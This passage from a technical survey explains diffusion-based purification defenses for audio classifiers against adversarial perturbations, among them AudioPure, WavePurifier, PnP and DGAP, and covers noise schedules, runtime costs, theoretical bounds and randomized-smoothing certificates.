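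Resynthesis does not hide the gradient either. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues computed the mel spectrogram with differentiable operations, so an attacker can backpropagate from the speaker score through the vocoder and the spectrogram to the original waveform.

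## How diffusion purification works on audio

Most denoisers learn to remove ordinary noise, which differs from an adversarial perturbation. Diffusion purification avoids this mismatch by adding Gaussian noise of known strength to the attacked recording (forward noising), then removing it with a network trained on exactly that noise (reverse denoising). The purification step t* sets the noise strength. If it is too low, the perturbation still works, and if it is too high, the speech disappears as well. The method comes from DiffPure, an image purifier that Nie and colleagues published in 2022.

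### The forward and reverse processes

A diffusion model learns to generate data by reversing a gradual noising process. *DiffWave* (2020) applied this to sound, with a network that turns white noise into a waveform in a fixed number of steps. The noising half needs no learning. Each step shrinks the signal slightly and adds a little fresh noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε_t.

Here ε_t is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every sample (in this section ε is noise, not the perturbation budget), and β_t is a small number from a fixed schedule. A sum of Gaussian noises is also Gaussian, so a single formula gives the result of the first t steps:

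x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, with ᾱ_t = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − β_t).

To train the denoising network ε_θ, the developer takes a clean recording x, picks a step t and a noise ε at random, and has the network predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is

E‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t)‖².

Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the average clean recording that could have produced x_t, so a diffusion model is a regression denoiser that works at many noise levels and takes the level as an input. Its noise prediction divided by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) also approximates the score ∇ log p_t(x_t), which points in the direction where the probability density of noisy recordings increases fastest.

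A reverse step subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise z:

x_{t−1} = (1/√(1 − β_t)) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

σ_t² = β_t · (1 − ᾱ_{t−1})/(1 − ᾱ_t) for t > 1, and σ₁² = β₁.

A purifier adds noise to the attacked recording and starts denoising it from step t*, whereas a generator starts from pure noise at the last step of the schedule.

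Removing the added noise does not by itself remove the perturbation δ. If the network predicted the added noise ε perfectly, subtracting the noise term from √ᾱ_t · (x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε and rescaling would give x + δ, with the perturbation intact. Purification therefore works only when the network treats δ as part of the noise. A network trained only on clean speech with Gaussian noise should do this if x + δ is a much less probable recording than x, which is the off-manifold assumption.

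### AudioPure step by step

AudioPure, the purifier that Wu and colleagues built for spoken digits, uses an existing DiffWave model without further training. The schedule published in *DiffWave* for this model has N = 200 steps, with β rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The default purification step is t* = 3, so AudioPure runs only the first 1.5% of the schedule:

1. Draw noise ε and compute x₃ = √ᾱ₃ · x_adv + √(1 − ᾱ₃) · ε from the attacked waveform x_adv.
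2. Apply the reverse step for t = 3, t = 2 and t = 1.
3. Compute the mel spectrogram of the resulting waveform.
4. Pass the spectrogram to the unchanged classifier.

When Wu and colleagues first used DiffPure's method, the output was still noisy and the classifier's accuracy fell. They traced the problem to two approximations in DiffPure, which models noising as a continuous process using a stochastic differential equation.

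The first is the reverse variance. DiffPure's equation adds noise of variance β_t at each reverse step, while DiffWave's training assumes the smaller σ_t² given above. Wu and colleagues switched to σ_t². The choice makes little difference for images. In DiffWave's schedule, however, β₂ is 0.0002 and σ₂² is 0.000067, so DiffPure's equation adds three times as much noise power at step 2, and twice as much at step 3. The two variances converge later in the schedule, but AudioPure uses only the earlier steps.

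The second is the noise schedule. DiffPure replaces the product ᾱ_t with the exponential of an integral over a smooth β(t), which is accurate when the steps are many and small. With DiffWave's 200 steps, the formula is inaccurate in the early steps. It gives a noise level of 0.0122 instead of 0.0100 at step 1, and 0.0273 instead of 0.0245 at step 3. By step 100 it is within 0.1% of the true value. The network takes the step number as an input and removes the amount of noise expected at that step, so the excess at step 3 leaves noise behind. Wu and colleagues took β_t and ᾱ_t directly from the discrete schedule, which also made the gradients for their adaptive attack more accurate.

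### How strong the noise is

With 200 steps from 0.0001 to 0.02, the schedule is simply β_t = 0.0001 · t. For the first step,

√(1 − ᾱ₁) = √0.0001 = 0.01.

For the third,

ᾱ₃ = 0.9999 × 0.9998 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.9994, and √(1 − ᾱ₃) ≈ √0.0006 ≈ 0.0245.

The table compares the noise at several steps with Wu and colleagues' L∞ limit of 0.002 per sample and gives the signal-to-noise ratio for speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1.

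| Purification step | Noise standard deviation | Multiple of the 0.002 limit | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 5 | 20 dB |
| 2 | 0.0173 | 9 | 15 dB |
| 3 | 0.0245 | 12 | 12 dB |
| 5 | 0.0387 | 19 | 8 dB |
| 10 | 0.0741 | 37 | 3 dB |

At the default setting, step 3, the noise has at least 150 times the power of the perturbation and is clearly audible. By step 10 it is almost as strong as the speech. The best setting depends on the size of the attack. In Wu and colleagues' tests with a ten-step adaptive attack, the best purification step was 1 for a perturbation limit of 0.002, 2 for 0.004, 3 for 0.008 and 5 for 0.016. The default therefore adds more noise than the smallest limit requires. The noise level at the best step was always between 2.4 and 5 times the limit.

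Comparing sample by sample overstates how well the noise masks the perturbation, because the noise is independent across samples while the attacker chooses all 16,000 perturbation values together. Along any direction in the 16,000-dimensional space, the noise at step 3 has a standard deviation of 0.0245. A perturbation that uses the full L∞ budget has a length of 0.253, which is about ten standard deviations at step 3 and 25 at step 1. Anyone who knew the clean recording and the perturbation could tell almost with certainty whether the noisy version contained it. Forward noising also barely shrinks the perturbation, which it scales by √ᾱ₃ = 0.9997.

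The noisy recording therefore still contains the perturbation, although the protected model may no longer detect it. The denoiser then has to remove it.

### Purifying the spectrogram

An image diffusion model can also purify spectrograms. For a variant called DiffSpec, Wu and colleagues trained an image model from scratch on 32 × 32 mel spectrograms of spoken digits, using the same 200 steps and the same range of β. DiffSpec computes the mel spectrogram, purifies it, and passes it to the classifier without converting it back to a waveform. It was slightly more accurate than AudioPure on clean digits, but its robust accuracy under adaptive L2 attack was much lower, at 49% compared with 84%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the spectrogram holds too little information; it has 1,024 values, while the waveform has 16,000 samples. DualPure, a 2024 system for speech commands, purifies in both the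 time domain and the time-frequency domain.

Full sentences raise another difficulty, because image models accept only pictures of a fixed size. In *WavePurifier*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut the spectrogram of a long recording into squares, purify each one with a public image model they fine-tuned on clean speech, and join the squares again. They then combine the new magnitudes with the phase of the attacked recording, convert the result to a waveform, and run a conventional noise-reduction algorithm to remove what the diffusion model left behind. Error rates fell steadily as the side of the squares grew from 64 to 128 to 256 points.

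WavePurifier's main addition is a separate purification step for each frequency band. The system purifies every square three times, at three strengths, and keeps one band from each run:

| Band | Purification step |
|---|---|
| 0–2 kHz | 56 |
| 2–4 kHz | 40 |
| 4–8 kHz | 40 |

To find these values, Guo and colleagues minimized a score based on character error rate (CER), which is word error rate computed on letters:

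CER(purified transcript, true text) − 0.1 · CER(transcript after noising only, attacker's text).

A low score means the purified transcript is close to the truth and the noise has disrupted the attacker's phrase. When all bands used the same step, 40 worked best against each of three attacks. Guo and colleagues then held the top band at 40 and varied the other two between 40 and 60. They concluded that low frequencies need intensive purification, which is surprising because their example shows strong purification damaging the low-frequency resonances that carry vowels. Their search could not have found the opposite, because it never purified the low band less than the high one.

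These step numbers are not comparable to AudioPure's. Image diffusion models usually increase the noise variance per step from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. On that schedule, the noise at step 40 has a standard deviation of 0.14, on a spectrogram rescaled to a fixed range. Guo and colleagues say forward noising works because it multiplies the difference between the attacked and clean spectrograms by √ᾱ_t. At step 40 that factor is 0.99, so shrinkage explains very little here either.

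Like the class-conditional GAN, WavePurifier preserves any changes the attacker made to the phase. AudioPure avoids this by working on the waveform, which changes magnitude and phase together. It also does not need inputs of a fixed length. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DiffWave on keyword recordings lasting between 0.48 and 1.92 seconds and purified them without cutting them up.

### Changing the noise, or dropping the denoiser

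Reverse denoising takes nearly all the computation in diffusion purification. To measure how much it contributes, Bai and colleagues tested AudioPure with and without it in front of a speaker verifier, using an attack that did not account for the purifier. At t* = 1 the equal error rate was 3.85% with the denoiser and 4.05% without it, and at t* = 3 the noise alone did slightly better. Scaling the recording by √ᾱ_t without adding noise gave no protection. They concluded that the noise provides most of the robustness.

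The result may reflect AudioPure's denoiser more than denoising in general. The last step of the reverse formula adds new noise with standard deviation σ₁ = √β₁ = 0.01, the same amount that forward noising adds at t* = 1, so even a perfect denoiser would return clean speech plus noise of 0.01. Bai and colleagues' quality measurements are consistent with this. The signal-to-distortion ratio was 12.49 dB after AudioPure and 12.42 dB after only adding noise of 0.01, and the PESQ speech-quality scores were 1.442 and 1.437. These measures cannot show whether the denoiser removed the perturbation, because the perturbation is far fainter than the noise. The pretrained model had also probably learned only from one-second recordings of digits, while the verification test used speech from online videos.

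Some of the same researchers had earlier taken the opposite approach with diffusion-based adversarial purification (DAP) in 2024, which skips forward noising and runs the reverse process directly on the attacked waveform. Its network is a DiffWave model that also receives the mel spectrogram to guide the denoising. It must be trained on a large set of adversarial recordings because its input at test time contains the bare perturbation instead of Gaussian noise. The output sounds better than AudioPure's. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, though, DAP was the weakest diffusion purifier under purifier-unaware attack, with an equal error rate of 28.15% compared with 3.85% for AudioPure, which is further evidence that the added noise matters.

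The Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP), which Bai and colleagues introduced in July 2026, keeps the noise and makes part of it learnable. A U-Net reads the recording and outputs a signal u(x), which PnP scales to a fixed size and mixes with random noise ε:

ε_ω(x) = λ · u(x) + √(1 − λ²) · ε.

With λ = 0.7, the learned and random parts have almost equal weights. One version, PnP-Gaussian, simply adds ε_ω to the recording. The other, PnP-Diff, puts it into the forward formula in place of Gaussian noise:

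x̂ = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_ω(x, t).

The verifier can score x̂ directly, with no denoising. To train the U-Net, Bai and colleagues froze a verifier and attacked it to produce an adversarial copy x_adv of each recording x. If s is the verifier's similarity score and x̂ and x̂_adv are the two outputs of PnP, the main part of the loss is

max(0, m − s(x, x̂)) + max(0, m − s(x, x̂_adv)).

For PnP-Diff, m is 0.9, so the loss pushes both outputs toward the speaker identity of the clean recording until their similarity to it reaches 0.9. Another term penalizes the energy of ε_ω.

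Unlike a denoiser's usual loss, this loss consists almost entirely of the protected model's scores, so training can place the noise where it disturbs the verifier least. Training therefore requires a particular verifier and attacks on it, but a predictor trained with one verifier also protected three others against attacks that did not account for the purifier.

PnP-Diff uses a 50-step schedule, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.05. Its noise level at step 1 is 0.01, the same as AudioPure's, but at step 2 it reaches 0.035, which is higher than AudioPure's at step 3. So PnP-Diff-2, the variant that stops at step 2, sounds much worse, with a signal-to-distortion ratio of 3.67 dB compared with 13.09 dB for PnP-Diff.

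When people will listen to the output, a denoiser can follow PnP-Diff. AudioPure's denoiser barely improved the sound, which Bai and colleagues attribute to its training on Gaussian noise. That cannot fully explain the result, because the denoiser also failed to clean up Gaussian noise at this level. A DiffWave model they trained on PnP's own noise raised the PESQ score from 1.61 to 3.59, but the equal error rate under purifier-unaware attack rose by one percentage point, to 5.45%.

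### Choosing the strength for each recording

All these systems use the same t* for every recording, although most recordings that reach a deployed system have no perturbation to remove. Sample-specific noise injection (SSNI), from 2025, replaces the shared t* with a value t(x) for each input and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. It estimates t(x) from the size of the score that a pretrained diffusion model computes, assuming that a recording far from the training data needs more noise. Bai and colleagues added SSNI to AudioPure and to PnP-Diff, but neither system performed consistently better than it did with a fixed step.

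SSNI uses only the diffusion model to judge an input. Detection-guided adaptive purification (DGAP), which Kayhan and Yan published in October 2026, uses the protected model, in this case a deepfake detector. Let s(v) be the detector's score for waveform v, higher when the speech seems more genuine, and let v̂_t be the same waveform after purification at step t. DGAP then works in three stages:

1. Probe: purify lightly, at step t_g, and measure the score gap d = s(v) − s(v̂ at t_g).
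2. Gate: compare d with a threshold η = μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on recordings without an attack.
3. Purify: if d > η, purify the original recording at a much higher step t_p and score the result. Otherwise, score the original recording untouched.

The gate relies on adversarial examples being fragile. An attack raises a fake recording's score, and light purification tends to lower it again, but it hardly changes an ordinary recording's score. If the gap averages 0.1 on unattacked recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and γ is 2, the threshold is 0.7. A recording whose score falls from 3.0 to 2.8 then passes through unchanged, while one whose score falls from 3.0 to −1.0 is sent to strong purification.

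Gating lets Kayhan and Yan purify flagged recordings more strongly than they could purify every recording. With AASIST as the detector, DGAP uses step 280 out of 1,000 on the recordings it flags, while the best single step for all recordings was 160. Using step 280 on all recordings made the detector worse on both clean and attacked ones, because it erased signs of synthesis.

The purifier resembles WavePurifier. It is an image diffusion model, fine-tuned on 256 × 256 pieces of spectrogram that each cover about two seconds, and it reuses the original phase. Reusing the phase matters more here than in speech recognition because all three detectors in the study take the raw waveform as input. Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned the model on both fake and genuine speech, since a model fine-tuned only on genuine speech might make a fake sound genuine, which would help the attacker.

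The gate runs without information about the attack, but Kayhan and Yan used attacks to tune its settings. They chose t_g, t_p and γ to minimize the sum of the equal error rates on clean and attacked development recordings, averaged over the same three attacks that they later used for testing. Performance against a very different attack could be lower. The gate also catches only recordings whose score drops, so it can detect fakes altered to pass as genuine, but not genuine speech altered to make the detector reject it.

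### Running cost

Bai and colleagues timed most of the waveform purifiers on the same NVIDIA L40S graphics card. The real-time factor is processing time divided by the length of the recording, so a value below 1 means the system keeps up with live speech. The figures include the speaker verifier's processing time.

| Front end | Real-time factor |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.006 |
| PnP-Diff | 0.014 |
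| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 0.017 |
| AudioPure, t* = 1 | 0.050 |
| DAP | 0.072 |
| AudioPure, t* = 3 | 0.132 |
| AudioPure with SSNI | 1.085 |

Each extra AudioPure step adds 0.041. SSNI takes about as long as 26 such steps, and nearly all of that time goes to calculating how strongly to purify. It is the only entry too slow for live use.

Timings from different studies are hard to compare. On an older card, the RTX 3090, Bai and colleagues measured a real-time factor of 0.212 for AudioPure at t* = 3. Wu and colleagues, using the same model of card, needed 1.02 seconds for a one-second clip, almost five times as long. Fixed overhead may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues found that the first purification step added 0.46 seconds and each later one about 0.24, and this extra start-up time takes up a larger share of the total for a one-second clip than for a longer recording.

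The spectrogram purifiers are far slower, because they run a large image model for dozens or hundreds of steps. Kayhan and Yan report the following average times per recording on an RTX A6000:

| Detector | Light probe | Strong purification | Average, unattacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 6.05 s | 42.34 s | 8.23 s | 45.46 s |
| RawGAT-ST | 9.07 s | 45.36 s | 10.06 s | 51.94 s |
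| Res-TSSDNet | 9.07 s | 24.19 s | 14.87 s | 30.87 s |

The strong runs used 280, 300 and 160 steps, at 0.151 seconds per step for all three detectors. At that rate, purifying a recording at step 160, the best single setting for AASIST, would take about 24 seconds. DGAP takes a third of that time on unattacked recordings, because its gate flags only 5.1% of them, and nearly twice that time on attacked ones. If the average recording lasts four seconds, DGAP's real-time factor for AASIST is about 2 without an attack and 11 with one. WavePurifier's three runs total 136 steps per recording, or roughly 20 seconds at the same rate.

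DGAP could therefore screen uploaded files but not a live call. An attacker could also easily slow the service down by sending recordings that trigger the gate. When DGAP runs in front of AASIST, each of these recordings occupies the graphics card for more than 40 seconds, whether or not it fools the detector.

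## What can be proved about purification

Diffusion purification works only if the denoiser treats the perturbation as part of the noise. Several papers offer proofs that it should, or that purification at least reduces the attacker's influence. The most encouraging proofs assume a perfect denoising network. Randomized smoothing gives guarantees even for imperfect networks, but the audio version uses about twenty times as much noise as AudioPure normally adds.

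### Forward noising makes distributions more alike

Let p be the distribution of clean recordings and q the distribution of attacked ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], with x drawn from p,

measures how easy it is to tell the two apart, and it is zero only if they are identical. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, the paper that introduced DiffPure, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved that forward noising always reduces this divergence. If p_t and q_t are the two distributions after noising up to time t, and β(t) is the noising rate, then

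dD(p_t ‖ q_t)/dt = −½ · β(t) · E‖∇ log p_t(x) − ∇ log q_t(x)‖² ≤ 0.

The proof requires both densities to be smooth and to fall off quickly far from the data. It does not involve the denoising network. Nie and colleagues treated noising as a continuous process, and *LoRID* (2024) contains a separate proof for the discrete steps that DiffWave uses.

Wu and colleagues restate the theorem for audio and conclude that more noising removes more of the perturbation. But the theorem holds for any two distributions, so noising also brings recordings of "yes" closer to recordings of "no", erasing the words along with the attack. Nie and colleagues recognize this and look for a noise level that removes the attack and keeps the words, but the theorem does not guarantee that such a level exists. It also does not establish how much the divergence falls, so the divergence might hardly have changed by the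 step where a purifier stops. And the theorem compares whole distributions, while an attacker may need only one recording to get through.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025) tested the idea on images in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. Purification brought the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, by a standard measure. But across several purifiers and noise levels, a closer match was not consistently associated with higher robustness.

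### The distance to the clean recording

Nie and colleagues also limited how far a purified recording x̂ can end up from the clean recording x. Let n be the number of samples, and let

σ = √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ)

be the standard deviation of the forward noise relative to the original recording, which is what σ means throughout this section. If the length of the network's score never exceeds C/2, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

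‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + σ · √(2n + 4√(n · log(1/ρ)) + 4 · log(1/ρ)) + ½ · log(1/ᾱ) · C.

The first term is the whole perturbation and the other two are positive, so the bound is always larger than the perturbation, as *ADBM* (2024) points out. The bound is smallest when there is no purification. It gives a reason to keep the noise low, but it can't show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

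For AudioPure's default setting and a one-second clip, the bound is very loose. At 95% probability, the second term is 0.0245 × 181 ≈ 4.4, which is 18 times an L2 perturbation of 0.253. A network that predicts the noise correctly at step 1 has a score with an L2 norm of √16000/0.01 ≈ 12,650, so C is at least 25,300 and the third term is about 7.6. The total is 12.3. Speech with an amplitude of 0.1 has an L2 norm of 12.65, so even a purifier that output silence would only slightly exceed the bound.

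Purification also increases the measured distance from the clean input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Yuezhang and Wei found that attacked images were an average distance of 1.08 from the clean image before purification and 3.64 afterwards. Structural similarity, a rough measure of how alike two images look, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Purification therefore works by replacing a small, carefully aimed perturbation with a larger, mostly random one, which a classifier may tolerate better, rather than by restoring the clean input.

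### The density argument

A third argument concerns where the output lands. In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) start an exact reverse process from an attacked recording x_adv, scaled by √ᾱ but without added noise. They prove that the probability density of the output x is

P(x | x_adv) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_adv‖² / (2σ²)).

This is Bayes' rule. The first factor is the density of natural recordings, and the second is the likelihood that Gaussian noise turned x into x_adv. A recording off the manifold has a p(x) near zero, so the purifier should almost never produce it. The second factor makes a recording far from x_adv exponentially unlikely. The purifier should therefore mostly produce natural speech close to the input, which should usually have the right label.

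Xiao and colleagues then consider a purifier that always returns the most probable x. It gives the right label if, for every recording x′ that f labels differently from the clean recording x,

(x_adv − x) · (x′ − x) < σ² · log(p(x)/p(x′)) + ½‖x′ − x‖².

When x and x′ are equally probable, the logarithm is zero, and the attack has to move the recording at least halfway to x′. Two unrelated recordings of amplitude 0.1 are about √2 × 12.65 ≈ 17.9 apart, so halfway is 8.9, or 35 times the budget of 0.253. If real purifiers behaved like this one, attacks within that budget would almost never succeed.

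The result depends on several idealizations. The condition uses the labels assigned by the protected model f, so a natural recording that f misclassifies counts as an x′, and it could be much closer to x than a recording of another word would be. The proof also requires p to be a twice-differentiable density. Speech confined to a manifold of zero thickness has no such density, so the manifold must have some thickness, and an attacker can perturb the recording within it.

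The biggest idealization is the exact score. Xiao and colleagues address it with a theorem that equates the divergence between the ideal and the learned output distributions with

½ · ∫ E[β(τ) · ‖∇ log p_τ(x) − s_θ(x, τ)‖²] dτ,

where s_θ is the learned score and the average is over noised clean data. This is essentially the training loss, so a well-trained network should come close to the ideal. However, the proof begins with reverse paths that start from the attacked recording and then switches to an average over noised clean recordings. The two agree on average when the starting points are themselves typical noised recordings. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong at a few unusual inputs, and an attacker searches for exactly those. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) make this objection in *DiffBreak*: the density argument assumes that the reverse process stays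 faithful to p, although the score network is itself a machine-learning model that an attacker can manipulate.

Even an exact score does not remove every small change. If natural recordings vary along some direction with standard deviation s, and the data are Gaussian, the best denoiser multiplies a change in that direction by

s² / (s² + σ²).

At AudioPure's default noise level, a change keeps 94% of its size along a direction with s = 0.1 and 4% along a direction with s = 0.005. The off-manifold part of the perturbation shrinks and the rest remains. Yuezhang and Wei derive the same pattern for the steps of a diffusion model.

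They also measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with the purifier's random draws fixed. The compression rate is the size of a random change after purification divided by its size before. The last column gives accuracy against a PGD attack that knows the draws.

| Purification step | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, known draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
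| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

Shrinking random changes by almost half gave practically no robustness. The last column assumes the attacker knows the random draws in advance, which real attackers can't, so it is a harsher test than a deployed system would face. It shows how much the denoiser contributes without the help of randomness, which is very little at light settings.

### How well the noise hides a perturbation

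Randomness could still protect the system if the noise made clean and attacked recordings indistinguishable. The total variation distance measures this. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions can assign to the same event, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. For two recordings an L2 distance d apart, after Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is

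TV = 2Φ(d / (2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

No later processing can increase this distance, so whatever the denoiser and the protected model do, the chance of a correct answer can't differ between the two recordings by more than TV. The table uses d = 0.253, speech of amplitude 0.1, and the 200-step DiffWave schedule.

| Noise σ | Nearest DiffWave step | Total variation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
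|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0245 | 3 | 0.9999998 | 12 dB |
| 0.074 | 10 | 0.91 | 3 dB |
| 0.25 | 34 | 0.39 | −8 dB |
| 0.5 | 66 | 0.20 | −14 dB |
| 1.0 | 117 | 0.10 | −20 dB |

At AudioPure's default of step 3, the limit on the drop in accuracy is almost 100 percentage points, so a system could be right every time on the clean recording and almost never on the attacked one. At σ = 0.5, however, a system that is right 75% of the time on the noised clean recording must be right at least 55% of the time on the attacked one.

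This proves that the noise cannot rule out an attack on AudioPure, although it doesn't prove that one exists. Any worst-case guarantee at step 3 would therefore have to come from the behavior of the trained networks. The same calculation applies to the score's accuracy. Suppose that, for a clean recording, one noise draw in a thousand puts the network's input in a region where its score is badly wrong. A perturbation of length 0.253 can raise that rate to about one in 200 at worst with σ = 0.5, but to practically every draw with σ = 0.0245.

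### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns heavy noise into a formal guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the version in common use in 2019. Denoised smoothing, which followed in 2020, puts a denoiser between the noise and an ordinary classifier, so the classifier needs no retraining. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. For one recording, the procedure is:

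1. Make many copies and add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each.
2. Find the diffusion step m with the same noise level, so that (1 − ᾱ_m)/ᾱ_m = σ², and multiply each noisy copy by √ᾱ_m to give x_m.
3. Denoise each copy in one shot: x̂ = (x_m − √(1 − ᾱ_m) · ε_θ(x_m, m)) / √ᾱ_m.
4. Classify the results. Take the most frequent label in a small first batch as the candidate, and count how often it appears among the remaining copies.
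5. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound p_A on the candidate's true probability. If p_A is above one half, certify the label. Otherwise, abstain.

The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

No perturbation with an L2 length below R can change the majority label. Xiao and colleagues give a more general formula for R, (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the second most likely label. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, the simpler formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) never overstates the radius. It gives a positive radius only when the winning label's probability is above 0.5, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states.

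The formula follows from how much a shift of length d can change a Gaussian. Among all classifiers that pick the candidate with probability p_A on the noised original, the worst one still picks it with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

after the shift. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.75, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 0.674 and the radius is 0.34.

This argument assumes nothing about the denoiser or its score. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, but it can't make the certificate false. The only uncertainty is statistical, and more samples reduce it.

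One-shot denoising is faster than denoising through every step, and *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* reports that classifiers are also more accurate on its output. DensePure, a system by Xiao and colleagues, benefits from more steps. It denoises each noisy copy 40 times with different random seeds, in ten steps each time, and uses the majority label as that copy's vote. On ImageNet photographs, this raised the share of images certified at radius 1.0 from 59.8% to 67.0%. Without the vote among the 40 labels, adding steps lowered certified accuracy, probably because the extra randomness sometimes moved the image to a different class. DensePure needs 400 network runs per noisy copy instead of one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses methods from differential privacy to extend certificates to guided denoising over many steps.

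### What AudioPure can certify

Wu and colleagues applied one-shot smoothing to spoken digits, with 100,000 noise samples for certification. They compared AudioPure with an ordinary classifier and one trained with Gaussian noise, both certified by the same procedure. The table gives the percentage of recordings that each system classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

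| System | σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 0.5 | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| AudioPure | 0.5 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 1.0 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| AudioPure | 1.0 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The denoiser helps a classifier that was not trained on noisy audio, and at larger radii it also works better than retraining the classifier. But at σ = 0.5, AudioPure certifies only 40% of recordings at radius 0.25, while its robust accuracy against an actual attack with an L2 budget of 0.253 was 84%.

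Most of the gap comes from the smoothing noise. AudioPure's accuracy on clean recordings is 97% at step 3 and 45% at σ = 0.5, so the noise lowers accuracy by 52 percentage points even without an attack. A large drop is expected because noise at σ = 0.5 has 25 times the power of speech with an amplitude of 0.1. Raising the required radius from 0 to 0.25 lowers accuracy by only five more points. Sampling error has little effect, because 100,000 votes are enough to estimate a probability near 0.7 to within about half a percentage point.

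The remaining difference comes from what the two numbers measure. The certificate covers every perturbation within the radius and assumes the worst classifier consistent with the votes, which the real one probably isn't, while the 84% is what was left after one particular attack. The certificate also applies to a vote over thousands of heavily noised copies and the 84% to a single pass with light noise, so the two figures aren't lower and upper bounds on the same system.

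Smoothing at AudioPure's usual noise level would not close the gap. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, p_A at 99.9% confidence would be 0.99993, and the radius would be

0.0245 × 3.81 ≈ 0.093,

a little over a third of the attack budget. Certifying 0.253 at that noise level would take more than 10²⁵ unanimous votes.

The noise formula in Wu and colleagues' appendix has √σ where smoothing uses σ. If their code followed it, the noise at the σ = 0.5 setting was 0.71. The certificates would still hold, because the true radii would be larger than those in the table.

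A certificate applies only to a system that takes the vote. At the 0.24 seconds per denoising step that Wu and colleagues measured, 100,000 runs in sequence would take more than six hours for a one-second clip, although batching would shorten this. Kassis and colleagues object to certified purification because the vote takes so much computation and because an attack can exceed the certified radius and remain imperceptible. In audio, auditory masking makes such attacks easier.

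### What an attack's gradient acts on

Kassis and colleagues' own theorem is an argument against purification. They consider a full-gradient attack averaged over random runs. Let Q(x) be the probability that the system misclassifies the purified version of input x, and let a path be the sequence of intermediate signals from step t* down to the output x̂₀. Then

Q(x) = ∫ P(error | x̂₀) · p_θ(path | x) d(path).

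If the path probabilities are smooth enough in x, the gradient can move inside the integral:

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(error | x̂₀) · ∇p_θ(path | x) d(path).

The classifier's chance of error on a given output does not depend on the input x, so only the probability that the purifier produces each path contributes to the gradient. Kassis and colleagues write the score network's parameters as θ_x, a function of the input. Their Theorem 3.1 states that the attack optimizes these parameters at every reverse step so that the purifier generates outputs the classifier misclassifies. They conclude that the attack targets the score network instead of the classifier.

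The derivation is correct, but it proves less than its wording suggests. The attacker changes only the input, and θ_x is notation for the different outputs that the same network, with fixed weights, then produces. The equation also holds for purifiers with nothing to exploit. If the front end only adds Gaussian noise, the path is the noisy recording, and the gradient still acts entirely on the front end's output distribution, even though there is no network. The equation holds for an exact score too, because the output density in Xiao and colleagues' formula changes smoothly with x_adv, yet attacks on such an ideal purifier could still fail at small budgets. The classifier also still matters, since a practical attack computes the same gradient by backpropagating through the classifier first.

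The theorem establishes that an attacker can optimize against a diffusion purifier as part of the system. There is no reason to expect projection onto the manifold to make the gradient vanish, and an attack can use the purifier without evading it. This undermines any argument for purification that treats the score as exact and the purifier as a fixed filter.

The theorem does not show how high Q can rise within a given perturbation budget, whether gradient steps will find the worst perturbation, or how many random runs the attacker must average to get a useful direction. Kassis and colleagues' claim that purification collapses therefore rests on their experiments with images. For audio, the effect of an attack depends on how the particular score network responds to perturbations that were not in its training data, which can be measured only by attacking that network.

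## Tests with attackers who ignore the purifier

Most published tests of audio purifiers use purifier-unaware attacks. This is realistic when the attacker prepared the recordings before the defender installed the purifier, or prepared them on a different system. The results also give an upper bound on how well the purifier can do against an attacker who knows about it. That attacker can still submit the same recordings, so the best adaptive attack within the budget does at least as much damage as the attacks in these tests, and may do far more.

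### Transcription

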